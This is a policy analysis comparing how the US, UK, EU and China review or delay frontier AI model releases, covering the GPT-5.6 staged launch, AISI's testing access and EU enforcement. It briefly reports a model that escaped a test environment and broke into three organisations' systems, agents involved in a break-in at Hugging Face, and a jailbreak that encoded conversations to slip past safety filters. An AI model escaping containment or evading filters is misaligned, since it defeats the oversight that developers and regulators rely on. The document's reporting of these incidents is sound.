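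The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Altman also spoke on 24 June to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. An anonymous source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to know that its safeguards were adequate.

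Altman told staff about the limited launch the same day. According to The Information, he wrote in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI's public wording was milder. Its launch announcement of 26 June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. That could mean the government had a veto over each name or only a chance to comment, but Altman's memo suggests a veto.

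OpenAI did not publish the names of the 20 or so companies. Bedrock, Amazon's platform for using AI models, was one way to access the model, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week.

Some private testers may have had the model for longer than the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes a post that the chief executive of the start-up MagicPath AI wrote on the model's general release, about having tested it "for months". The version tested may have been an earlier one.

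The limits ended after CAISI did more testing and OpenAI met with officials. OpenAI also sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI announced late on 7 July that the general launch would be on 9 July, and began widening the preview worldwide in the meantime.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official's statement fits the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409, but it is harder to reconcile with the fact that the Commerce Secretary wanted every relevant office to approve the model and that officials vetted individual customers.

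### What changed in 13 days

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, but he didn't specify them in the reported remarks. The differences between the system cards OpenAI published for the preview and for the general launch give some indication of what changed.

The model itself seems to have stayed the same. For instance, its scores for refusing dangerous biology requests are identical to three decimal places in the two cards, though OpenAI may not have repeated those tests.

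The safeguards and the rules for access did change. In the July card, OpenAI announced a "more conservative approach" to hacking requests, which it had not mentioned in June. It estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That estimate doesn't compare them with the preview's safeguards, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI tightened them in those two weeks. Users whose harmless requests were blocked could retry them on a weaker model.

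OpenAI also added security requirements for individual members of its programme for vetted security researchers, and promised "additional steps to restrict access to high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions". That promise looks the most like a result of the talks, because DW reported that American officials were worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit the software flaws such models find.

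The automated monitor that screens for dangerous hacking requests performed about as well after the delay as before it. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI reported that the monitor caught 81.6% of dangerous cases in the June card, compared with 80.6% in July. The detection rate rose from 71.6% to 74.9% for dangerous requests and fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.8%, for dangerous answers.

OpenAI also narrowed one of its claims. In June it justified wide access by saying that its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In the same passage of the July card, it claimed only that they were better at finding and fixing flaws than at "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The new wording does not rule out successful attacks on poorly defended targets. AISI had judged GPT-5.6 Sol capable of attacking at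 least small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside them.

The request did not cause all of these changes. OpenAI was already working with outside attackers and would have kept adjusting its safeguards without government involvement. But a general launch on 26 June would have exposed the public version to attackers while that work was unfinished.

### Later releases

It is unclear whether officials reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 before release, or whether they had any of them delayed or changed. A staged release does not prove that the government asked for it. OpenAI had its own reason to release GPT-6 Astra in stages, since it had classed the model as "critical" in cybersecurity. Anthropic attributed its later pause in general releases to the state of its misuse classifiers.

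Approving customers one by one would also be hard to repeat because there are so many versions. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for GPT-6 Cyber, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Officials would have to start again every few weeks if they vetted the first customers for every version, but if they did so only for the first version, an update could add abilities that nobody in government had examined.

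### Why OpenAI agreed

One explanation is that OpenAI and the government wanted much the same thing. The company had started showing officials the model before the export-control order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order can't explain why it began. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was phasing the launch partly because benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. It also wanted to use the preview to find out whether the new safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Altman later called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Anthropic had also held back Mythos Preview in April without being asked.

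The other explanation is that OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that resisted. Lutnick's letter had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market 12 days before Lutnick and Altman spoke. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, a source said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI also complained publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, among others. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That reason makes most sense if OpenAI thought refusing could have led to a longer delay.

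Each explanation is probably right about part of the decision. OpenAI expected some kind of staged release and might well have chosen one itself. Pressure better explains the limit of about 20 companies and the government's approval of each company, because OpenAI expected neither and nothing in its account suggests that it wanted them.

The Mythos Preview dispute loosely fits this view. Before the June order, officials objected to Anthropic's planned expansion, and within five weeks the company more than doubled it. After the order, OpenAI took only days to accept terms it disliked. But these are only two cases, and they involve different companies and different requests. The contrast would also mostly disappear if officials had withdrawn their objection to Anthropic's plan.

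Better evidence could come from several places:

- **OpenAI's launch plans from early June.** If they already included a preview for about 20 companies, the request changed little.
- **Records of the talks.** A mention of export controls on 24 June would be strong evidence of pressure, though Lutnick may not have needed to mention them.
- **A refusal.** If a developer turned down a request and officials did nothing, other companies would have less to fear.
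- **A court ruling that using a model is not an export.** If developers kept agreeing to requests after losing that reason to worry, shared interests would be the better explanation.
- **A longer or poorly justified request.** A company that shares the government's concerns should agree more readily when the evidence of danger is good. A frightened company would agree either way.

Whether the government persuaded or coerced a developer may matter in court. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them in order to suppress views the government dislikes. A developer would have to convince a judge that releasing a model is protected speech, and the government would reply that it was concerned about hacking, not anyone's views. The developer would also need proof of a threat, which is hard to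 get when the important conversations take place by phone.

### What a request leaves out

An informal delay is quick and can end as soon as officials are satisfied. The GPT-5.6 delay lasted 13 days, compared with 18 days for the legal restriction on Fable 5, and some customers had access throughout. Officials can also tailor a request to the case more easily than an export rule written for other products.

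Officials gave no public reason for the request. The explanation about "Mythos-like" abilities came from an anonymous source, and OpenAI's own assessment put the model below its highest level of cyber risk. Outsiders therefore can't tell which test result worried the government, or which one reassured it by 7 July. The next developer can't learn from the case what to fix before its own launch.

The request also had no fixed end date. Altman hoped for a general release in a couple of weeks. The 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409 would not have limited OpenAI's delay, because the delay came after the trusted partners had received the model. Including the month of previews, the government was involved for about six weeks before the public launch, though it may not have had hands-on access for all of that time.

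A company that the government kept off OpenAI's list had no published criteria to meet, no official decision to challenge and no one to appeal to. OpenAI was in a similar position, because the White House maintained that it had neither granted nor withheld permission. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government's approach was a "backdoor licensing regime." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described it as informal licensing without consistent rules.

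Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had most of the same faults, but because it was a formal order, the company and its customers could at least challenge it in court.

Unequal treatment may be the most serious commercial problem. About 20 companies got access to what OpenAI considered its best model two weeks before their competitors did. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6's general launch, and Axios reported no similar limits on them. Their models may have been weaker at hacking, which would justify the difference, but outsiders can't check this without a published threshold.

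The administration may also have had a financial interest. On the day of the general launch, Quartz (2026) reported that Altman had confirmed continuing talks about the government taking an equity stake in OpenAI. There is no evidence that these talks affected how the government treated GPT-5.6. But a government that owned part of one developer would profit from its launches while asking competitors to postpone theirs.

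## Britain's early testing and its lack of legal power

When the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force two of Anthropic's models offline. The British government has no comparable power over the developers whose models it tests. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has relied on their consent since 2023, an approach that proved insufficient in September 2026.

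### What AISI is and how it gets models

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It does research and advises ministers but is not a regulator. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, which only legislation could change. It also has no power to stop a release.

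AISI receives models because companies have promised to cooperate, first at Bletchley Park in 2023 and later in memoranda of understanding with the British government. Anthropic signed one in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. OpenAI's memorandum is, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. A developer that withholds a model from AISI therefore does not break the law, and AISI can't take it to court.

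The promises were slow to take effect. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that developers were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. Two months later Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test models before release. Access has since improved. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, and that autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

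### What the tests changed

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers more than 30 models, some of which the institute tested only after release. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. But the expert effort needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement was due to AISI.

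The developers' own accounts are better evidence of AISI's influence. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had fixed the software or retrained the classifiers in response to some of them. The same month, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak that British and American government testers had built by encoding harmful conversations so that its filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to counter that whole type of attack. In 2026 OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that AISI reported in GPT-5.6.

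Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the annual report of AISI's parent department and credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Companies have reason to welcome this work, since they get free testing by skilled attackers and can fix the faults in private. None of these accounts describes a developer postponing a launch because of AISI's findings, so they are evidence of better safeguards but not of influence over release dates.

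### September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Jones reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

AISI had good reason to test the model. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and that it had the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. Claude Fable 5.1, which went on general release the same day, is the same model with stricter safeguards. British users could therefore use a version of a model whose full abilities the British government had been unable to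 check in advance.

Anthropic did give at least one outside evaluator, METR, access for 10 business days, but METR assessed only the model's ability to do AI research (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a small number of its own tests. Its work was useful but couldn't replace AISI's tests of hacking and biological risks.

AISI was still working with OpenAI at the time. Jones reports that it tested GPT-6 Astra in the week the model launched, though it is unclear how much testing it finished before the launch. The Cabinet Office responded to the news about Mythos 5.1 by saying AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". It didn't complain publicly or threaten to legislate. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reported fears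 of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

On 24 September Politico reported a likely explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped to slow GPT-5.6, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior administration official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If so, the policy had attracted little notice, perhaps because earlier American tests had finished in time for AISI to do its own.

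A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Accounts differ on how many models AISI missed.

| Model | Launch | What is known about AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
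| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of the launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Withheld, according to ITPro only |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Withheld, according to ITPro only |

The last two rows come from a second ITPro article, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which links the White House request to the models launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro. Other reports name only Mythos 5.1, so it is the only clear case.

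It is also uncertain whether the request led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that it did, which fits Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government. But the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's report, and no published account gives the date of the request.

The White House had reversed its position by 11 October. American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration, according to a *Telegraph* report that The Straits Times summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher adds that the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

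Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was 40 days counting from the release of Mythos 5.1. The reports of the reversal mention no written guarantee, and it is unclear which later models AISI has tested before launch.

### What a place in the queue costs

The White House asked the companies to give US agencies access first. How this affects AISI depends on the developer's launch plan. Executive Order 14409 lets US agencies have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. If the agencies used all 30 days and AISI had to wait until they finished, it would get the model on the same day as the partners.

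With a staged release like that of GPT-5.6, AISI would then have 13 days before the public launch, longer than any of its recent tests whose length is public. But if the developer released the model to everyone as soon as the American review ended, AISI would have no time to test it before launch. Testing at the same time as the Americans would avoid this, though the developer would have to support two teams at once.

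The administration's reason for going first has some merit. If a model can find flaws in American government networks, officials will want to repair them before more people have the model, even people in an allied government. That supports a short head start, but it is a less convincing reason to keep AISI out until after launch, when thousands of people may already be using a version of the model.

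### The case for relying on goodwill

Supporters of voluntary access can reasonably argue that it gives AISI information that would be hard to get by law, such as its inside view of OpenAI's safety monitor during the GPT-5.6 tests. A law could require a company to supply a working model, but it would be much harder to write one that makes engineers explain where they think the safeguards are weakest. If AISI's findings could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer.

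Trust also lets AISI report a weakness privately and check the fix a few days later, whereas a regulator might have to open a formal case first.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear in September. Anthropic had more reason than most companies to want British testing, and Amodei was calling on governments that same month to "pace the frontier". But the company also needed to stay on good terms with Washington, because the Commerce Department could still reimpose the June export controls. Anthropic may have valued AISI's tests as much as ever and still decided that it could not risk ignoring the White House.

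AISI's access therefore depends on both the developer and the US government, and Britain can compel neither. Narayan's lobbying brought a reversal within weeks, and a regulator that had to warn Anthropic, hear its reply and impose a penalty might well have taken longer. But a concession won by lobbying can be withdrawn just as easily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, and suggest that it also build up other work, such as setting standards for private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI developers are doing.

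### British proposals for a law

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won the election, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence. Two years later, AISI still had no legal power to enforce those agreements.

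Ministers have struggled to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). On 12 October, the day after news of the American reversal, Narayan gave a speech in London. Butcher had reported beforehand that the minister would warn against leaving frontier developers to regulate themselves.

The legal change expected from the speech was much narrower than that warning. The government planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the duty of companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. A power company, for example, would have to tell the government after an attack, but the rule would not require the developer of the model used in the attack to notify anyone before releasing it.

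A private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, would go further by banning anyone from building superintelligent AI in Britain. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict systems that might lead to it. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present it to Parliament on 8 September. The duty to monitor could give AISI a legal reason to see models early, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support. The ban would also have little effect on companies that train their models in the United States.

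Prime Minister Andy Burnham has concentrated on an international agreement. On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to him about the pace of AI development, and he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors warned that developers already use AI to create its successors and that there is evidence this is speeding up progress, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

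Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that humans must keep control of AI. The letter shows that AISI can get the prime minister's attention without any legal powers, but it doesn't help AISI get access to the next model.

### What a statute could do about foreign developers

Parliament can make laws for companies abroad, but enforcing them is harder. The closest British example, the Online Safety Act 2023, covers foreign websites with many British users and lets the regulator Ofcom fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. In 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and it refused to pay.

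The largest AI developers would find it harder to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and paying customers in Britain, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so all three have staff and property within the jurisdiction of British courts. The law would have most force against Google DeepMind, which might respond by moving some of its sensitive work abroad.

If Parliament required developers to give AISI 20 working days with a frontier model before offering it to British users, a company planning a worldwide launch could give AISI that time before launching anywhere, or it could launch elsewhere on schedule and in Britain four weeks later. In the second case AISI would get its tests, but a criminal abroad could use the model against a British hospital from the first day, before the hospital's security staff had access to it.

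The same law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. To cover such a model, Parliament would have to base the duty on the developer's presence in Britain or on its sale of any model there. A company might then give up the British market rather than comply, though one with as many British customers as OpenAI would lose a lot of business by doing so.

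American law could still block British testing. Lutnick's June letter covered every foreign national, with no exception for the British officials who test models. If the Commerce Department sent a similar letter about an unreleased model, a developer could face criminal penalties in the United States for obeying the British law. The developer would almost certainly comply with the letter and keep the model out of Britain.

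A statute would be more useful against an informal request like the one in September. Anthropic could have told the White House that British law required it to give AISI the model, and officials would have had to either issue a formal order or accept the tests. A duty only to give notice would be even easier to defend, because a model's name and launch date reveal little about its technology. AISI would at least know which model it had not received and could ask for access before the launch.

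Britain could also prohibit a release, but only within its own territory. It could stop a company from selling a model to British users, much as Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to a website. It couldn't prevent a launch in California, and if the developer published the weights there, people in Britain could still download them.

For models built in the United States, an agreement with Washington would help AISI more than a British statute could. The agreement could let AISI test alongside the American agencies and give both a minimum number of days. Burnham's G20 plan might lead to such an agreement, but Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

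## Notice and restriction powers in the European Union and China

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law that requires developers to report their largest models to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and lets the Commission order a model off the market. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers requests for information but had not restricted any frontier model. China's internet regulator keeps chatbots from the public until it has reviewed them, but it mainly checks their answers for forbidden content.

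### Two weeks' notice, months before launch

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra requirements for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", those capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Anthropic's framework.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the text on the Commission's *Article 52* page. The developer usually learns this before the model meets the condition. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers can normally predict that a run will cross the threshold because they plan training carefully and allocate the computing power in advance.

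Even a developer that claimed not to have known its training run would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have little time. If a run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations lasts 90 days at a steady rate, it passes 10<sup>25</sup> on the third day, and the notice is due by day 17. The EU therefore already requires a version of the early notice that Belfield recommends.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which could be little more than a computing estimate. Article 52 doesn't require a launch date or a forecast of dangerous abilities. Updates may not need a new notice, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later work on the same large training run as part of the same model. A developer could therefore release several stronger versions after a single notice.

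Developers may argue that their model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. None of these steps delays a launch, because Article 52 doesn't require a developer to wait for a reply.

### From a request for documents to a withdrawal

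The European Commission's *Article 93* lets officials "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine, which the European Commission's *Article 101* caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million, though it might still launch if it expected to earn more than that from the model.

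The Commission would normally take several steps first. Its AI Office, which handles these rules, can hold a structured dialogue with the developer and then request documents under the European Commission's *Article 91*. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer has complied, the office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk.

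The Commission can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Officials would probably want an evaluation anyway, because EU courts also require measures to be proportionate.

Once an evaluation begins, the office can demand more than CAISI or AISI gets from developers that volunteer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

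In emergencies, the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears, on a first examination, to have broken the Act. A dangerous model is therefore not enough by itself, though a developer that launched one with poor safeguards would probably also be in breach. The regulation came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

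A developer would have grounds to challenge an interim order. The AI Act's articles on enforcement against model developers don't mention such orders. The Commission created the power in a regulation that was supposed to supply "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a court might decide that the Commission exceeded its authority. The regulation also sets no expiry date for an interim order, unlike the FRONTIER Act.

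A fine takes longer. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to answer.

### The Code's deadline for the risk report

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code, so the company has to show compliance by other means. The code fills in much of what Article 52 leaves out.

Signatories to the Code must have a framework describing how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires them to confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must also complete a full risk assessment before launch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers these requirements "far beyond current industry practices".

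The developer sends the assessment to the AI Office in a Model Report, which covers the risks, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the report as due before release, but the Code's wording is slightly looser. The office must have the report by the time the developer places the model on the market, so a developer could send it on the morning of the launch.

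The Code allows a developer to delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer is proceeding and how the model changes the overall risk, but the detailed evidence can arrive three weeks after the model's public release.

### One launch on the EU calendar

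A hypothetical American developer commits its computing power on 1 March 2027 to a training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It finishes the run on 30 June and plans to launch worldwide on 1 September.

| Date in 2027 | What the developer must do or does | What the Commission knows or can do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Last day to give notice under Article 52 | Learns of the model and can begin a dialogue |
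| 12 April | Last day to confirm the framework, if it gave notice on 15 March | Can read how the developer plans to manage the risks |
| 30 June | Finishes training | Can ask for access to a complete model, though the developer may dispute this |
| 1 September | Launches the model and owes the Model Report | Sees the full risk assessment for the first time |
| 22 September | Last day for a delayed Model Report | May have had only the interim report for three weeks |

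The Commission would know about the model 170 days before its launch. But if it waited for the report, it would have no time to act on the risk assessment before the launch.

To do better, the AI Office would have to request access to the model. If it asked on 30 June and the developer gave access on 14 July, testers could work for 20 business days and finish on 10 August. Officials would then have about three weeks to decide whether to ask for safeguards or order an interim ban. This schedule would require them to have learned the launch date in a dialogue, consulted the board in time and kept staff available.

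They might also have to win a legal argument in July. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The developer could refuse access on the grounds that an unreleased model is still in development. The Commission could reply that the duty to notify plainly covers models before launch, so the exclusion cannot put them entirely outside the Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluation before release among the new powers, but no court has ruled on the point.

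Officials could most easily justify an early ban against a developer that never sent the notice, because it would have broken the Act before launching anything. They would have a much weaker case against a developer that had met every deadline but built a model they feared.

If the developer staged the release and first offered the model only to American companies, it might not yet have placed the model on the EU market. In that case, the Model Report would not be due until European customers got access. In the meantime, the Commission could follow public reports about the model but would have no authority over the American launch.

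### Four months of enforcement

Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the AI Act to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The date for enforcement against model developers remained 2 August 2026.

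Before its powers began, the Commission met Anthropic several times about Mythos Preview but had not gained access to it by May. A spokesperson said the Commission would secure access "if needed" once those powers took effect.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it had also questioned OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that reached the internet during testing and got into three organisations' systems. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

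On 11 September a Commission spokesperson raised the possibility of stronger measures, saying the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

By 6 December, 126 days after enforcement began, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January.

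Whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act applies to models that escape a test environment, and lawyers told reporters that its research exemption may cover testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested to Bloomberg that the lab incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

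The exemption for models not yet on the market may be less of an obstacle for the Commission in OpenAI's case than it seems. The agents ran on both the unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release two days before the break-in. If Sol was available in Europe by then, OpenAI could hardly claim that the exemption covered it.

The office is also short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended recruiting as aggressively as AISI. Martino Lena (2026) adds in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that more access won't be enough while developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough.

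The European Commission's powers may still be useful despite its four months of caution. The incidents happened during testing, so the Commission had no launch date to meet, and it makes sense to ask questions before accusing anyone. The Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where these fall short. A developer might well strengthen its safeguards during a dialogue, knowing that a fine could follow. But the dialogues are private, so outsiders can't tell whether any have changed or postponed a release.

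### China's review of public chatbots

China's main rule on chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other agencies. A company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers general-purpose chatbots open to the public.

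The company first tests its own service, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office with information about its training data and content-filtering methods. The provincial office examines the application and can try the service itself. The national CAC makes the final decision.

Companies wait for the CAC's decision before they open a chatbot to the public, although the process is called a "filing". Under an older rule on recommendation algorithms, a filing only informs the regulator, and companies can submit it up to ten working days after a service starts. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but at first gave it only to invited users. It opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect, and several other Chinese developers opened theirs at the same time. The CAC can't have caused the whole wait of more than five months, because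 the measures weren't in force for most of it.

The measures set no deadline for the full review. The algorithm rule gives officials 30 working days once an application is complete, but companies have often needed several months for the whole process. The CAC reported that 302 services had completed it by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, or about 20 a month. A company whose product uses an already approved model can file a shorter registration with its local CAC office.

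### What the Chinese tests look for

A February 2024 technical document set out what companies must test, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

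Under that document, a company must have at least 2,000 test questions and try at least 1,000 of them on its chatbot, which must give acceptable answers to 90% of those tried. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

These tests measure a chatbot's answers under fairly ordinary use. Unlike AISI's tests, they don't measure what a skilled attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, or whether the model could take over a corporate network. The 2024 document mentions malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that deceive people or copy themselves, but only as longer-term concerns. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control in more detail but isn't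 binding.

China's filing rules don't make tests for hacking, biological risks and other dangers a condition of launch, although the country has the expertise to run them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published such tests of leading models in 2025.

The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months, or sell access only abroad, without filing. The measures don't mention the publication of weights, and uploading them is hard to describe as offering a service to the public, though a company that ran a public chatbot in China on those weights would have to file. The domestic chatbot review therefore did little to control GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai released worldwide.

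### Why China's power delays launches and Europe's does not

| Question | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| When do officials get notice? | Usually months before launch, but the risk report can arrive on launch day | Before a public service opens, with test results |
| What stops a launch? | An order or request from the Commission | The lack of a completed filing |
| What can officials test? | Wide legal access to the model, with a small evaluation unit | Mostly content; separate institutes can test dangerous abilities |
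| What have they done? | Requests for information by early December 2026 | Reviewed hundreds of services before they opened |
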